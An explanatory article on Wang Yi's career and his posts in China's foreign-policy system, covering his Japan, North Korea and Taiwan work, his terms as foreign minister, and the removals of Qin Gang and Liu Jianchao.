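# Wang Yi: the career of China's foreign minister and how AI entered his work

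## What posts does Wang Yi hold, and what power do they carry?

Wang Yi is China's foreign minister and the senior diplomat of the Chinese Communist Party, which governs the country. Born in Beijing in October 1953, he trained as a Japan specialist, ran the government's Taiwan Affairs Office from 2008 to 2013, and has been foreign minister since March 2013 except for seven months in 2022–23. He was still in office on 3 December 2026, when he held talks in Beijing with Xavier Bettel, Luxembourg's deputy prime minister, according to *China's top diplomat holds talks with deputy PM of Luxembourg* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua.

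*Wang Yi*, the official biography from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists three current titles. He is a member of the Politburo, the party's leadership body of about two dozen people. He directs the Office of the Central Foreign Affairs Commission (the Commission Office), the permanent staff of the party body that sets and coordinates foreign policy. He is also minister of foreign affairs. The ministry lists the two party titles first and the minister's post, the one foreigners know best, last.

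### From Xi Jinping down to the ministry

China's government has a premier, a cabinet called the State Council, and ministries under the cabinet. The Communist Party has a separate hierarchy, whose bodies direct the government. Xi Jinping heads the party as general secretary, represents the state as president, and chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. He and six colleagues form the Politburo Standing Committee, the top leaders within the Politburo.

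Scholars disagree about how much the seven members of the Standing Committee still decide together. Sun (2022), director of the China program at the Stimson Center in Washington, testified in *Statement before the U.S.-China Economic & Security Review Commission* that the general secretary used to be the first among equals. Other members could dissent on foreign policy, and occasionally one of them prevailed. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, Jiang Zemin, then the party leader, called two enlarged meetings of the Standing Committee to decide whether China should change its policy towards the United States. Sun finds it hard to imagine the members challenging Xi's decisions today. In 2021 Chatham House, the London institute, described a more collegial process, in which the Standing Committee still decides matters of vital importance and its members often take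 advice from ministries first.

In a third account, *Statement for the Record*, the political scientist Jean-Pierre Cabestan (2022) argues that meetings of the Standing Committee probably just endorse foreign-policy decisions that the Foreign Ministry has prepared and the Commission Office has finalised. He says this is even more true of the full Politburo, whose published agendas rarely include foreign policy. The party does not publish minutes of these meetings, so all three accounts rest partly on inference. In each account, people above Wang have the final say on big decisions, but if Cabestan is right, the official who finalises the proposals has a good deal of influence over what those people approve.

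Xi chairs the Central Foreign Affairs Commission, and Premier Li Qiang is his deputy. The party created it in March 2018 by upgrading an older and looser "leading small group". The party has never published a full list of members, but Sun's list includes the ministries of foreign affairs, defence, commerce, state security and public security, along with the party departments for propaganda and for relations with foreign parties. The commission's authority also has a basis in statute. Article 9 of the 2023 foreign relations law, in China Daily's translation, *The Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China* (2023), makes "the central leading body for foreign affairs" responsible for policy making, deliberation and coordination. In Chinese official usage "central" refers to the party, so a state law puts a party body in charge of foreign policy.

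The commission seems to meet rarely. It held its first plenary meeting in May 2018, and by January 2022 Cabestan had found no public announcement of another, though it may have met in secret. Its members, a dozen or more of the busiest officials in China, are hard to assemble, so the commission appears to leave much of its work to its Office. Cabestan estimates that the Office has perhaps 100 to 200 staff. That is too few to manage the foreign relations of a large country, and the Office relies on the ministries for staff work and expertise.

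The Foreign Ministry does most of that work. It is the largest of the foreign-affairs bureaucracies, and its main job is to carry out policy. It runs 279 embassies and consulates, according to *China's Foreign Affairs Apparatus Grapples with Succession Challenges* (Cunningham, 2025).

According to Sun, ministries and agencies send reports and recommendations to the Commission Office. The Office consults the agencies concerned, settles less important and procedural matters itself, and drafts a recommendation on the rest for the top leader. Insiders gave a fuller description in 2011, when Dai Bingguo ran the Office and Hu Jintao led the party. They said that ministries handled most procedural issues among themselves. Dai had wide latitude over whatever reached him and took to Hu only what he could not decide with certainty, and Hu took to the Standing Committee only what he could not decide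 alone. That account predates Xi's leadership, and its description of when the leader consults the Standing Committee is the part most likely to be out of date.

### What each post allows him to do

Wang's seat on the Politburo, which he has held since October 2022, carries no foreign-policy duties of its own, but it gives him rank. The director of the Commission Office has to coordinate ministries that have their own interests, and a Politburo member outranks nearly all of their ministers. No rule requires the director to sit on the Politburo, but every director since 2018 has, and Cunningham reads this as a deliberate choice by the leadership to tighten party oversight of the diplomats. As a Politburo member, Wang answers to Xi and the Standing Committee. He is one of two dozen members, and if Cabestan is right, the Politburo mostly hears about foreign policy after others have settled it.

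Most of Wang's influence over policy comes from directing the Commission Office, a post he has held since 1 January 2023. The director prepares decisions for Xi, reconciles the agencies' positions, and checks that they carry out what the commission has decided. The Foreign Ministry and the International Liaison Department, which handles the party's relations with foreign political parties, both report to the Office. The director answers to Xi, who chairs the commission. Xi also chairs many other party bodies, more than his predecessors did, and Cabestan argues that this load has forced him to rely on a few trusted aides to formulate policy. In that sense, centralisation under Xi has expanded the director's job.

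This power has limits, most clearly in military matters. The Central Military Commission leads the navy, the coast guard and the maritime militia (fishing and other civilian boats under military direction) in the South China Sea and the East China Sea. The Commission Office has coordinated policy on maritime rights since 2018, but it does not command the ships. When a Chinese coast guard vessel blocks a foreign one, Wang may have to defend an action that he did not order. Cabestan also doubts that the military gives diplomats all the information they need to make informed decisions. Two other party bodies, also chaired by Xi, cover national security and Taiwan. Officials other than the director can also influence Xi. When Cabestan wrote, Ding Xuexiang, the head of the party's General Office, sat in on all of Xi's conversations with foreign leaders.

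As foreign minister, Wang runs the ministry and its embassies, receives and visits other foreign ministers, and explains Chinese policy in public. Article 14 of the foreign relations law, in a translation from China Briefing (2023), assigns the ministry to handle diplomatic affairs and to undertake the diplomatic exchanges of party and state leaders with their foreign counterparts. The minister answers to the premier, who nominates him for the legislature's approval, and within the party to the director of the Commission Office. Wang has held both posts since July 2023.

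The minister's powers are narrower than the title suggests. Under Article 12 of the same law, the State Council as a whole manages foreign affairs and concludes treaties. The Ministry of Commerce handles trade. When Cabestan described the system, that ministry also controlled the foreign-aid budget, even though a separate aid agency had opened in 2018, and the commerce ministry's staff in each embassy managed the money. Other departments do much of the technical work on newer subjects such as AI.

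He does not fully control his own staff either. In 2019 the party made Qi Yu, an official from its personnel department with no diplomatic experience, the ministry's party secretary. Qi was to take charge of personnel while Wang remained responsible for carrying out Xi's foreign policies, according to the South China Morning Post's *Diplomatic novice picked for top Communist Party job at China’s foreign ministry*. Qi still held the post when Cunningham wrote in late 2025. Wang is much more senior, so he can presumably get his way on appointments he cares about, but Qi handles routine promotions.

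### Why the foreign minister is usually the junior

The foreign minister is the chief diplomat in most countries, but has not been in China for about twenty years. The political scientist Guoguang Wu traces the stages of this change in *Emergence of the Central Office of Foreign Affairs* (2021). According to Wu, the foreign ministry was stronger than the Commission Office through the 1980s and most of the 1990s. The Office was then a small advisory unit under the State Council. Its directors ranked with deputy ministers, while a foreign minister such as Qian Qichen could hold a seat on the Politburo.

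The Office began to gain power after the army crushed the Tiananmen protests in 1989. Chinese leaders wanted to deal with the White House out of public view, which was easier through a little-known office than through a prominent ministry. In 1998 Jiang Zemin moved the Office from the government to the party. His successor, Hu Jintao, had trouble controlling a Foreign Ministry that Jiang had shaped, and in 2005 he put Dai Bingguo in charge of the Office as a check on the minister. Early in Hu's second term Dai also became a State Councillor, a government rank above minister and below vice-premier, so the head of the Office outranked the foreign minister for the first time.

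Xi kept this arrangement. In 2013 he gave the Office to Yang Jiechi, the outgoing foreign minister, who was by then a State Councillor, and Wang took over the ministry one level below. Five years later both men were promoted, Wang to State Councillor and Yang to the Politburo, so Yang still outranked Wang. Wu explains the arrangement mainly by successive party leaders' wish to control diplomacy personally. It also met a more practical need. By the 2010s a dozen or more ministries and party departments had foreign business of their own, and someone more senior had to coordinate them because a foreign minister has no authority over his fellow ministers.

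| Period | Foreign minister | Head of the Commission Office | Senior post |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2013 – March 2018 | Wang Yi | Yang Jiechi (from August 2013; Dai Bingguo before him) | Yang's |
| March 2018 – December 2022 | Wang Yi | Yang Jiechi | Yang's |
| January – July 2023 | Qin Gang | Wang Yi | Wang's |
| Since 25 July 2023 | Wang Yi | Wang Yi | Wang holds both |

For almost ten years, the minister whom foreign governments met most often was China's second-ranking diplomat. The table doesn't show that Wang joined the Politburo in October 2022, when Yang left it. For the last ten weeks of that year, Wang therefore had the higher party rank, though Yang kept the higher office.

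### What changes when one person holds both jobs

Wang became foreign minister again in July 2023, when the party removed Qin Gang after seven months in the job. He also kept his post at the Commission Office, which Catterall (2023) called the more senior position. Nobody seems to have planned for him to hold both posts for long, but he has now done so for more than three years.

The main effect is that the person who prepares decisions for Xi also carries them out. Previously, the minister's public statements came from what The Diplomat's *When Wang Yi Speaks, It's Not Just China's Foreign Minister Talking* (2026) calls the "execution layer". Foreign governments discounted them a little because a more senior official might qualify them later, and they have less reason to do so now. The magazine gives the example of policy towards the United States, where the party had one vocabulary for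 the long-term struggle with America and the ministry had another for the daily work of summits and talks. Different people spoke for the party and the ministry, and the gap between them caused friction, but Wang now speaks for both.

The article overstates Wang's position in two places. It says no one in modern Chinese history has held all three roles at once, but Chen Yi, foreign minister from 1958 to 1972, came at least as close. In 1958 he was also a Politburo member, head of the party's foreign affairs group and director of the State Council office that served it. Unlike Wang, Chen led the group itself. The article also says foreign listeners conclude that no higher authority can reinterpret Wang's words, but Xi can. At the March 2026 press conference that prompted the article, Wang credited Xi with charting China's course over the past year and called diplomacy between heads of state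 the anchor of the whole effort, according to a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Wang Yi* (2026). In his message to readers on *The Minister*, a page of the ministry's website, he also promises to follow Xi's thought on diplomacy. Chinese officials routinely write this way, so the words are poor evidence of how much Wang shapes policy in private, though they do show that he doesn't claim a policy line of his own.

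Holding both posts probably has drawbacks as well. The Commission Office exists partly to settle disputes between the Foreign Ministry and its rivals, above all the Ministry of Commerce, and Wang now oversees that process while leading one of the parties. There is no public evidence of how commerce officials feel about this. The arrangement also leaves no senior diplomat to question the Foreign Ministry's drafts before they reach Xi, as Yang could when he ran the office and Wang was minister.

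Wang was a State Councillor from 2018 to 2023 but did not regain that rank when he returned to the ministry. State Councillors join the premier and vice-premiers at the State Council's executive meetings, where an ordinary minister has no regular seat. The loss is minor because Wang sits on the Politburo, which counts for more than any government rank he has given up. His absence from the Standing Committee matters more. That committee meets at least once a week, and Sun notes that nobody had ever reached it through a career in foreign policy. Wang's Commission Office usually organises the committee's special sessions on emergencies abroad, but he has no vote in them.

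## How did a Japan specialist rise to run Taiwan policy?

Wang started his first job in September 1969, a month before he turned sixteen, on a farm in Heilongjiang, the north-eastern province on the Soviet border. He worked for the province's Production and Construction Corps, which opened up land for farming under military control. Mao Zedong was then sending millions of urban teenagers to the countryside, and Wang stayed for eight years. In *The new face of Chinese diplomacy*, a 2013 profile in The Christian Science Monitor, a university classmate recalled that Wang studied literature and history by himself during those years.

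Wang got into university through the national entrance examination, which the government restored in 1977 after a gap of more than ten years. *The work an envoy did to improve ties with Japan* (Li and Hu, 2007), a profile in the state newspaper China Daily, counts him among the 270,000 who passed and says he started Japanese at the Beijing Second Foreign Languages Institute in March 1978. Some online biographies say December 1977, but the World Economic Forum's profile puts him at a research institute of the posts and telecommunications ministry in 1977–78, which fits the later date better. It was a good time to learn Japanese, since China and Japan signed a treaty of peace and friendship in August 1978. Wang joined the Communist Party in 1981 and the Foreign Ministry's Asian department in 1982.

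Wang's official biography from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists a first degree and a master's in economics. Some online biographies add a doctorate in international relations from China Foreign Affairs University, begun in 1999. He could have studied part-time while working, as many Chinese officials did, but the ministry has no obvious reason to leave out a higher degree, so the doctorate remains unconfirmed.

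Wang married the daughter of Qian Jiadong, a former foreign-affairs aide to Premier Zhou Enlai. One story, repeated without evidence, holds that Qian placed him in the foreign ministry's Asian department. The Christian Science Monitor reports the marriage but not the favour, without stating whether the couple had married by 1982, when Wang joined the ministry. He may not have needed the help, since the state assigned most graduates to jobs in those years and the ministry needed Japanese speakers. The connection may well have helped him later, though nobody has identified an instance.

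Wang rose quickly after he went to the Tokyo embassy as a counsellor in 1989, and he held its third-ranking post before he left in 1994. He became head of the Asian department in 1995, spent about six months as a visiting scholar at Georgetown University in Washington in 1997–98, and returned to be assistant minister and head of policy research. In 2001, at 47, he became the ministry's youngest vice-minister. That May he summoned the Japanese ambassador to object to official visits to the Yasukuni shrine in Tokyo, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Wang Yi Expound China's Solemn Position on Yasukuni Shrine* (2001). He spent much of the next six years on that subject.

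### The first talks on North Korea's nuclear programme

Wang first became widely known abroad in 2003. North Korea had announced in January that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It wanted to bargain with the United States alone, but the Americans insisted that China take part. According to the Japanese journalist Yoichi Funabashi, whose account The Christian Science Monitor repeats, Wang tried to satisfy both sides at a Beijing banquet for the three delegations. Halfway through, he and his deputy left for the toilet, and the other Chinese diplomats slipped out one by one until the Americans were alone with the North Koreans. The Americans declined to discuss anything of substance.

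A larger format worked better, but the breakthrough was mostly the work of Dai Bingguo, then also a vice-minister. According to a Chinese participant's account in China Daily (2017), Dai won Kim Jong-il's consent to six-country talks in July 2003. Wang followed in early August with three days of talks in Pyongyang and returned with North Korea's agreement to meet later that month.

The talks opened on 27 August, with Wang leading the Chinese delegation and hosting the two Koreas, the United States, Japan and Russia. Two days later he announced that the six had reached a consensus on several points. They wanted a peaceful settlement and a peninsula free of nuclear weapons, they accepted that North Korea's security concerns needed to be addressed, and they would keep talking and avoid steps that made things worse. This was Wang's summary as host, and the order of steps was still unresolved.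 According to the Arms Control Association's *Countries Meet to Discuss N. Korean Nuclear Stand-off*, Washington wanted North Korea to dismantle its weapons before discussing security guarantees, while Pyongyang wanted a non-aggression pact first. North Korea cast doubt on a second round almost as soon as the delegations had gone home.

Wang then told reporters in Manila on 1 September that American policy towards North Korea was the main problem, an unusual remark for a mediator. The Acronym Institute's *Six-Party Talks on the North Korea Nuclear Crisis, Beijing, August 27-29* records the comment. He still led the Chinese side at the third round in June 2004. The talks' best-known result, the joint statement of September 2005 in which North Korea promised to give up its nuclear weapons, came a year after he had left for Tokyo. Li and Hu praise him for smoothing the way for the talks. That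 is fair in that he ran the early rounds and kept the talks going, but he did not start the process alone.

### Ambassador in a bad year

When Wang arrived in Tokyo as ambassador in September 2004, the leaders of China and Japan had stopped visiting each other because of Japanese prime minister Junichiro Koizumi's visits to Yasukuni. The Shinto shrine honours Japan's war dead, including 14 men whom the Allies tried as Class-A war criminals after 1945. Koizumi, who took office in 2001, went every year and said he was praying for peace. In June 2005, Wang told a friendship association that China had never objected to ordinary Japanese mourning their relatives there, but could not accept leaders who represented the government paying their respects to war criminals.

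In April 2005 he also told a meeting at the headquarters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) that the visits violated a "gentleman's agreement" made by Yasuhiro Nakasone, who was prime minister when a visit in 1985 caused a similar crisis. *No End to History* (Przystup, 2005) records that Nakasone denied the next day that any such agreement existed and telephoned the Chinese embassy to protest. *Abe and China*, by the political scientist You (2006), treats the agreement as real but cites no document. It says the prime minister and the speaker of parliament were to stay away, and China was to keep quiet about visits by other politicians. An unwritten agreement is hard to verify, and each side may have remembered the version that suited it.

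In early April, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against Japan's bid for a permanent seat on the United Nations Security Council, and then against new Japanese history textbooks. On the weekend of 9–10 April, as many as 10,000 people marched in Beijing, and some broke windows at the Japanese embassy while Chinese police looked on.

The Japanese government summoned Wang twice. On 4 April he told the vice-minister, Shotaro Yachi, that his government was not behind the demonstrations and that Chinese law would protect foreigners. On 10 April the foreign minister, Nobutaka Machimura, demanded an apology and compensation. According to Przystup, Wang read out his instructions from Beijing, then added that problems Japan had raised were behind the trouble. Machimura got no apology from Wang, or from China's foreign minister and state councillor, whom he met in Beijing a week later. The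 party's propaganda department moved to end the protests at a briefing for 3,500 officials on 19 April.

An ambassador in a crisis mostly delivers messages that other people have written. When Koizumi went to Yasukuni again in October 2005, Wang and the South Korean ambassador both came to protest. Machimura told reporters that both acted on instructions from their capitals and carried written talking points, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan's *Press Conference by Foreign Minister Nobutaka Machimura* (2005). Wang had more freedom over tone. Speaking in Japanese at a news conference the following month, he compared the visits to "pouring salt on an open wound" but also called the state of relations unacceptable and wanted them repaired quickly, the American broadcaster VOA reported.

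Wang could also be difficult. In March 2006 China's foreign minister, Li Zhaoxing, attacked the shrine visits at his annual press conference, and Yachi tried to reach Wang to protest. Wang ignored repeated calls, reportedly saying that he was busy, and the two had a heated conversation when Yachi got through. A day later Wang went to the Japanese ministry to protest a Japanese minister's remarks on Taiwan. That weekend Li called Wang an "excellent and experienced" diplomat, according to *FM*, a China Daily report (Qin, 2006).

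Between protests he tried to win over the Japanese public. He gave more than 100 lectures in three years, by Li and Hu's count. In one, to cadets at Japan's National Defense Academy, he argued that China's defence budget of $30.2 billion was smaller than Japan's $45.4 billion, though foreign analysts widely doubted that China's published figure covered all of its military spending. He also invited about 300 of the embassy's neighbours to a party, many of whom had never been inside the compound. None of this changed Koizumi's mind about visiting the Yasukuni Shrine. Koizumi made his last visit as prime minister on 15 August 2006, the anniversary of Japan's surrender, and left office the next month.

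### Who ended the quarrel?

Shinzo Abe, his successor, had defended the shrine visits for years, yet he visited Beijing within two weeks of taking office. Cheung, in *Japan's Domestic Politics and China Policy*, attributes this to Abe's position at home. He faced an upper-house election in 2007, the LDP wanted a stable government going into it, and his advisers thought a dispute with China over Yasukuni would only destabilize the new cabinet. Abe therefore refused to say whether he had visited the shrine or would visit it, which allowed him to stay away without appearing to obey Beijing.

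China had to decide whether Abe's silence about the Yasukuni shrine was enough. Cheung and You both name Dai Bingguo as China's main negotiator with Yachi. In an informal meeting in February 2006, Yachi told Dai that refusing a visit by Abe would give him an excuse to go to the shrine. In late September, You writes, Dai left Tokyo without a deal and returned the next day to reach one. Both governments would remove "political obstacles", a phrase that China could take to include Yasukuni and Abe could use without mentioning the shrine. You thinks Dai could not have flown back without President Hu Jintao's personal approval. Przystup's *Ice Breaks at the Summit* instead names Assistant Minister Cui Tiankai as Yachi's counterpart in the September meetings, and none of these accounts describes Wang as leading the talks.

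Wang did have a part in arranging the summit. Cheung notes that he often met Hidenao Nakagawa, one of Abe's closest allies. According to a Japanese newspaper report that Przystup cites, Wang and Cui dined with Nakagawa in late September, and Nakagawa assured them that Abe would not attend the shrine's spring festival in 2007. Wang and Yachi completed the arrangements for the summit on 2 and 3 October, and Abe landed in Beijing on the 8th. Another newspaper said that, on Hu's order, China had accepted the date without the firm assurances it had wanted.

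The documents show that Wang, as ambassador, kept a useful political contact, carried messages and settled the details of a visit that others had agreed to. Chinese accounts credit him with somewhat more. Liu Jiangyong, a Japan scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Li and Hu that Wang and his team "played their role in thawing the ice", a modest claim that the evidence supports.

The best evidence of how well Wang read Japan is a leaked American cable, US Embassy Tokyo's *Chinese Ambassador on Premier's Visit, History Issues, North Korea* (2007). In April 2007 he asked the American ambassador, Thomas Schieffer, whether Abe had really changed his views on history or was taking whatever position helped him politically. Schieffer replied that if China seemed to be ordering Abe to avoid the shrine, the pressure on him to go would grow. Wang agreed, and said better relations had given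 Abe "political capital" that he would not want to lose. Cheung later gave a similar explanation. Wang also warned that a visit by Abe would do more damage than Koizumi's had, a message he presumably hoped Schieffer would pass on.

### Taiwan and a formula with two meanings

Wang returned to China in September 2007 as the vice-minister in charge of the foreign ministry's daily business. In June 2008 he moved to the Taiwan Affairs Office, a party and government body, and rose to ministerial rank. The leadership seems never to have publicly explained why it chose a Japan specialist. But Taiwan had come up constantly in his dealings with Tokyo. He had also just watched two governments get past a dispute with wording that each could interpret in its own way, and his new job depended on similar wording.

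Beijing claims self-governing Taiwan as part of China. Neither government recognises the other, so since the early 1990s they have negotiated through two semi-official bodies, the Straits Exchange Foundation for Taiwan and the Association for Relations Across the Taiwan Straits for the mainland. In 1992 these bodies discussed the recognition of notarised documents and had to address whether the documents came from one country or two. The "1992 Consensus" refers to whatever they agreed on that question.

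In Beijing's version, both sides belong to one China and will work towards reunification. The Kuomintang (KMT), the Taiwanese party that favours closer ties with the mainland, adds that each side keeps its own interpretation of what "one China" means. President Ma Ying-jeou of the KMT defined it that way in *President Ma addresses Mainland Affairs Council* (2015), from Taiwan's Presidential Office. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), the KMT's main rival, denies that there was any consensus. Under the DPP, Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council has said that Beijing used the talks on documents as a pretext to demand acceptance of its one-China principle, according to MEMRI, an American organisation that translates foreign media.

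Ma became president in May 2008 and endorsed his version of the consensus. Beijing did not adopt the part about separate interpretations, but it accepted Ma's position as good enough to restart talks that had lapsed in the 1990s. The Taiwan Affairs Office worked out the mainland's positions and supervised the mainland's association, whose chairman, Chen Yunlin, signed the agreements. Chen had run the office before Wang. Wang never met publicly with his counterpart at the Mainland Affairs Council. According to Brookings, the Washington think tank, the heads of the two offices first did so in February 2014, almost a year after Wang left.

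The first results came in June 2008, when a deal allowed weekend charter flights. Agreements that November opened regular direct air, shipping and postal links. Until then, most passengers and cargo had gone through a third place such as Hong Kong. The most important agreement, the Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement (ECFA) of June 2010, cut tariffs on an "early harvest" of 539 categories of goods from Taiwan and 267 from the mainland. It also committed both sides to negotiate further opening.

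Its opponents in Taiwan, led by the DPP, expected cheap imports to hurt small firms and farmers, and they feared that tying the economy to the mainland would give Beijing a hold over Taiwan's politics. In response to the economic objection, a spokeswoman for Wang's office said the mainland would get far less out of the early harvest than Taiwan, measured by either the value of the goods or their share of the market. Wang gave figures to a gathering of Taiwanese business executives to support this. The lists support this claim, but the imbalance did nothing to calm the political fear, because a government trying to buy influence would also be expected to offer generous terms.

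Wang answered the second objection by urging patience. He told overseas Chinese in New York that economic ties came first and that complex political and military issues "cannot be talked about" for the time being, according to a Reuters report reproduced in China Digital Times' *China Says In No Rush To Talk Politics With Taiwan*. Critics worried that he was only postponing those talks. An article in the Taipei Times (2010) argued that China seemed to have changed its approach once it had ECFA, and that a gap had opened between the two sides over what they had in common. It also quoted a KMT official who took the progress of the previous two years as proof that the consensus worked. Both views could be right, since the consensus helped the two sides sign trade and transport agreements but gave them no shared idea of what those agreements would lead to.

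Beijing strengthened its commitment to the 1992 Consensus in November 2012, when the party wrote it into its congress report. According to Romberg, an American specialist on Taiwan, no document of such authority had mentioned it before. Hu Jintao delivered the report. In a speech on 31 December 2008, he had also set out the policy of "peaceful development" that Wang restated throughout his time in the job. As in Tokyo, Wang was carrying out policy set by the top leadership, but he now ran the office that turned it into agreements.

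Wang returned to the Foreign Ministry as minister in March 2013, when China was already in a bitter dispute with Japan over islands in the East China Sea. Paul Evans, a Canadian scholar who had known him for years, told The Christian Science Monitor that Wang knew Japan deeply but was "not necessarily soft" on it.

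## What did he do as foreign minister, and why did he return in 2023?

When Wang took over the ministry, China was giving up a cautious foreign policy that had lasted more than twenty years. After 1989 Deng Xiaoping, the country's paramount leader, advised his colleagues to keep a low profile abroad while China grew richer, advice known in English as "hide your strength, bide your time". Xi wanted a larger role for China, and in October 2013 he told a party conference on relations with neighbouring countries to strive for achievement.

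At his first annual press conference as minister, on 8 March 2014, Wang was asked what had struck him most about the past year's diplomacy, and he answered "active". According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2014), he cited visits by Xi and the premier to 22 countries, about 800 agreements, and a Chinese warship's escort of shipments of Syria's chemical weapons. He also promised that China would "put forward more Chinese proposals" and play a bigger role in global problems and regional crises. The Diplomat's *Wang Yi Outlines China's Foreign Policy Vision* (2014) called the programme ambitious.

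He was less accommodating about territory. He said China would never bully smaller countries but would never accept "unreasonable demands" from them either. When a Japanese reporter mentioned comparisons between Asia and Europe before the First World War, Wang replied that "2014 is not 1914, still less 1894". Japan went to war with a much weaker China in 1894.

Xi set out the new approach most fully in a speech that November. Swaine's *Xi Jinping’s Address to the Central Conference* describes the speech as "more activist and security-oriented". By March 2016, Wang was quoting Xi's line that the world wanted to see China's solutions and that "China cannot be absent" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2016).

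Wang continued to work on Taiwan during his first term as foreign minister. After Taiwan's voters elected a DPP president in 2016, Beijing stepped up its efforts to win over the governments that still recognised the island. Panama switched recognition to Beijing in 2017, the Dominican Republic and El Salvador in 2018, and Solomon Islands in 2019. Taiwan had 23 diplomatic partners when Wang became minister and 14 when he left at the end of 2022.

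### Ottawa and Anchorage

On 1 June 2016 Wang stood beside Canada's foreign minister, Stéphane Dion, at a news conference in Ottawa. Amanda Connolly of the news site iPolitics asked Dion about human rights in China and about Kevin Garratt, a Canadian whom China was holding on spying charges. Although she had not asked Wang anything, he answered. "Your question is full of prejudice and arrogance," he told her, in the wording Catterall gives, and he warned her not to ask such irresponsible questions again. He also asked whether she had ever been to China.

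Dion did not object at the time, but Prime Minister Justin Trudeau later said Canadian officials had complained to Wang and to the Chinese ambassador. The episode made Wang a celebrity in China on the social network Weibo, where a fan club gained more than 130,000 followers. A minister can prepare lines on human rights in advance, but nobody required Wang to answer a question meant for his host, so the outburst is fairly good evidence of his own temper or his judgement about what would please people at home.

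Wang was more restrained in Anchorage, Alaska, in March 2021, at the first high-level meeting between China and the Biden administration. Antony Blinken, the American secretary of state, opened with Xinjiang, Hong Kong, Taiwan, cyberattacks and economic pressure on American allies. Yang Jiechi, still Wang's superior, replied for about 15 minutes and delivered the meeting's best-remembered line, that the United States was not qualified to speak to China from a position of strength.

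Wang spoke next and more briefly. He complained that Washington had announced new sanctions over Hong Kong just before the Chinese delegation set out, and said this was no way to welcome guests. He also said China would not accept unwarranted accusations. He endorsed his superior's message but added little to it, so we learn more from the meeting about the two men's ranks than about Wang's views.

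### Does "wolf warrior" fit him?

The label comes from *Wolf Warrior* and its sequel, Chinese action films of 2015 and 2017 about a soldier who defeats foreign mercenaries. Around 2020, journalists began applying it to Chinese diplomats who answered criticism with insults, threats or sarcasm, often on social media. The best-known was Zhao Lijian, a ministry spokesman who suggested in March 2020 that the American army might have brought the coronavirus to Wuhan.

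Wang arguably belongs among the diplomats who took a more aggressive tone. Catterall, of the news agency AFP, argues that Wang's scolding in Ottawa anticipated the tone that Chinese diplomacy soon adopted. In November 2019, according to press reports, Wang told a gathering for the ministry's 70th anniversary that diplomats should show more "fighting spirit". The following May he denied that China picked fights, but said its diplomats had "principles and guts". That August, in Germany, he threatened that the speaker of the Czech senate would pay a "heavy price" for visiting Taiwan. The German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, told him at a joint press conference that threats had no place in Europe's dealings with partners.

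But Wang usually put the message more mildly than his spokesmen did. On the same European tour, he said in Norway that China had been first to report the virus, but that this did not prove the virus came from China, a much milder claim than accusing the American army. In 2018 he made the first official visit to Japan by a Chinese foreign minister in more than eight years, and much of his later work was repairing relations. Colleagues in the ministry are said to like him, which is surprising given his image but does not contradict it.

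The label fits some of his performances, especially on Taiwan and human rights, but is a poor description of his career. Wang bears some responsibility for how Zhao and his colleagues behaved, because he ran their ministry and publicly defended their manner when he could have reined it in.

### Minister, superior, minister again

In October 2022 the party put Wang on the Politburo, a few days after his sixty-ninth birthday. By custom, leaders aged 68 or older retire at a party congress and younger ones may stay. The custom is unwritten, and Xi, also 69, had just ignored it. Qin Gang replaced Wang as foreign minister on 30 December, and two days later Wang moved up to the Commission Office.

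Qin was 56 and had been an aide to Xi and ambassador in Washington. He met visiting diplomats in Beijing on 25 June 2023 and then disappeared. The ministry cited health reasons and gave no details, according to Reuters' *China replaces foreign minister Qin after mysterious absence*. On 25 July the legislature's standing committee removed him and reappointed Wang, who had been standing in for him at meetings abroad.

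The authorities have announced little else. Asia Society's *What Could Happen Now That Qin Gang is Out as Foreign Minister?* noted that the official wording was "removed" rather than the harsher "dismissed", and that Qin kept his rank as State Councillor. This would fit either illness or an unfinished investigation. He lost the rank in October 2023. In February 2024 he resigned from the legislature, from which disgraced officials are normally expelled, and that July the party's Central Committee, its body of about 200 senior members, also accepted his resignation.

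Press reports offered a reason for Qin's removal that the party has never confirmed. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2023 that senior officials had heard of an inquiry into an extramarital affair during Qin's time in Washington. Others speculated about a spying scandal. Because the procedure was gentle and Qin kept his party membership, Cunningham infers that investigators found misconduct short of a crime. That inference is reasonable, but it cannot identify the misconduct.

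Beijing also did not explain why it chose Wang. He was available, knew the job, and already supervised the ministry from the Commission Office. Asia Society saw two further advantages. An experienced minister reduced the risk of mistakes while relations with the United States were recovering from a crisis and Xi was expected in San Francisco that November. A new minister would also have become the likely heir to Wang's Politburo seat in 2027, and Xi may not have wanted to rush that choice. Asia Society's analysts expected the arrangement to be temporary because doing both jobs would strain one person.

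### The search for a successor

Many foreign analysts expected Liu Jianchao, head of the party's International Liaison Department, to take over. He had been ambassador to the Philippines and Indonesia and had led a campaign to bring corrupt officials back from abroad. In January 2024 he visited the United States and met Blinken and White House officials. *Liu Jianchao*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, called him a "shadow" foreign minister.

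Liu's last reported engagement was in Algiers on 30 July 2025. Five people told Reuters that officials took him away for questioning in early August (*Prominent Chinese diplomat Liu Jianchao taken for questioning, sources say*, Interaksyon, 2025). The party had still said nothing when Liu Haixing, who is not related to him, took over his department at the end of September (Associated Press, 2025).

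Confirmation came a year later, on 29 October 2026, when the Central Committee approved a report on Liu Jianchao's "serious violations of discipline and law" and endorsed the Politburo's decision to expel him from the party, according to Caixin's *62岁中联部原部长刘建超被开除党籍* (2026). The phrase usually refers to corruption but does not specify an act. Before the verdict, Cunningham had considered whether Liu had committed real offences, perhaps during his years as an anti-corruption official, or had been removed to clear the way for another candidate. The finding supports the first explanation but does not rule out the second, because party investigators can choose whom to examine.

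Liu was one of many officials to fall. The same meeting endorsed the expulsion of 33 people. *China’s Communist Party pledges tighter discipline ahead of 2027 congress* (Loo, 2026) reported an estimate by Chen Gang, a researcher at the National University of Singapore, that about a fifth of the Central Committee's full members had gone since 2022. Liu's fall may therefore have had nothing to do with foreign policy or Wang.

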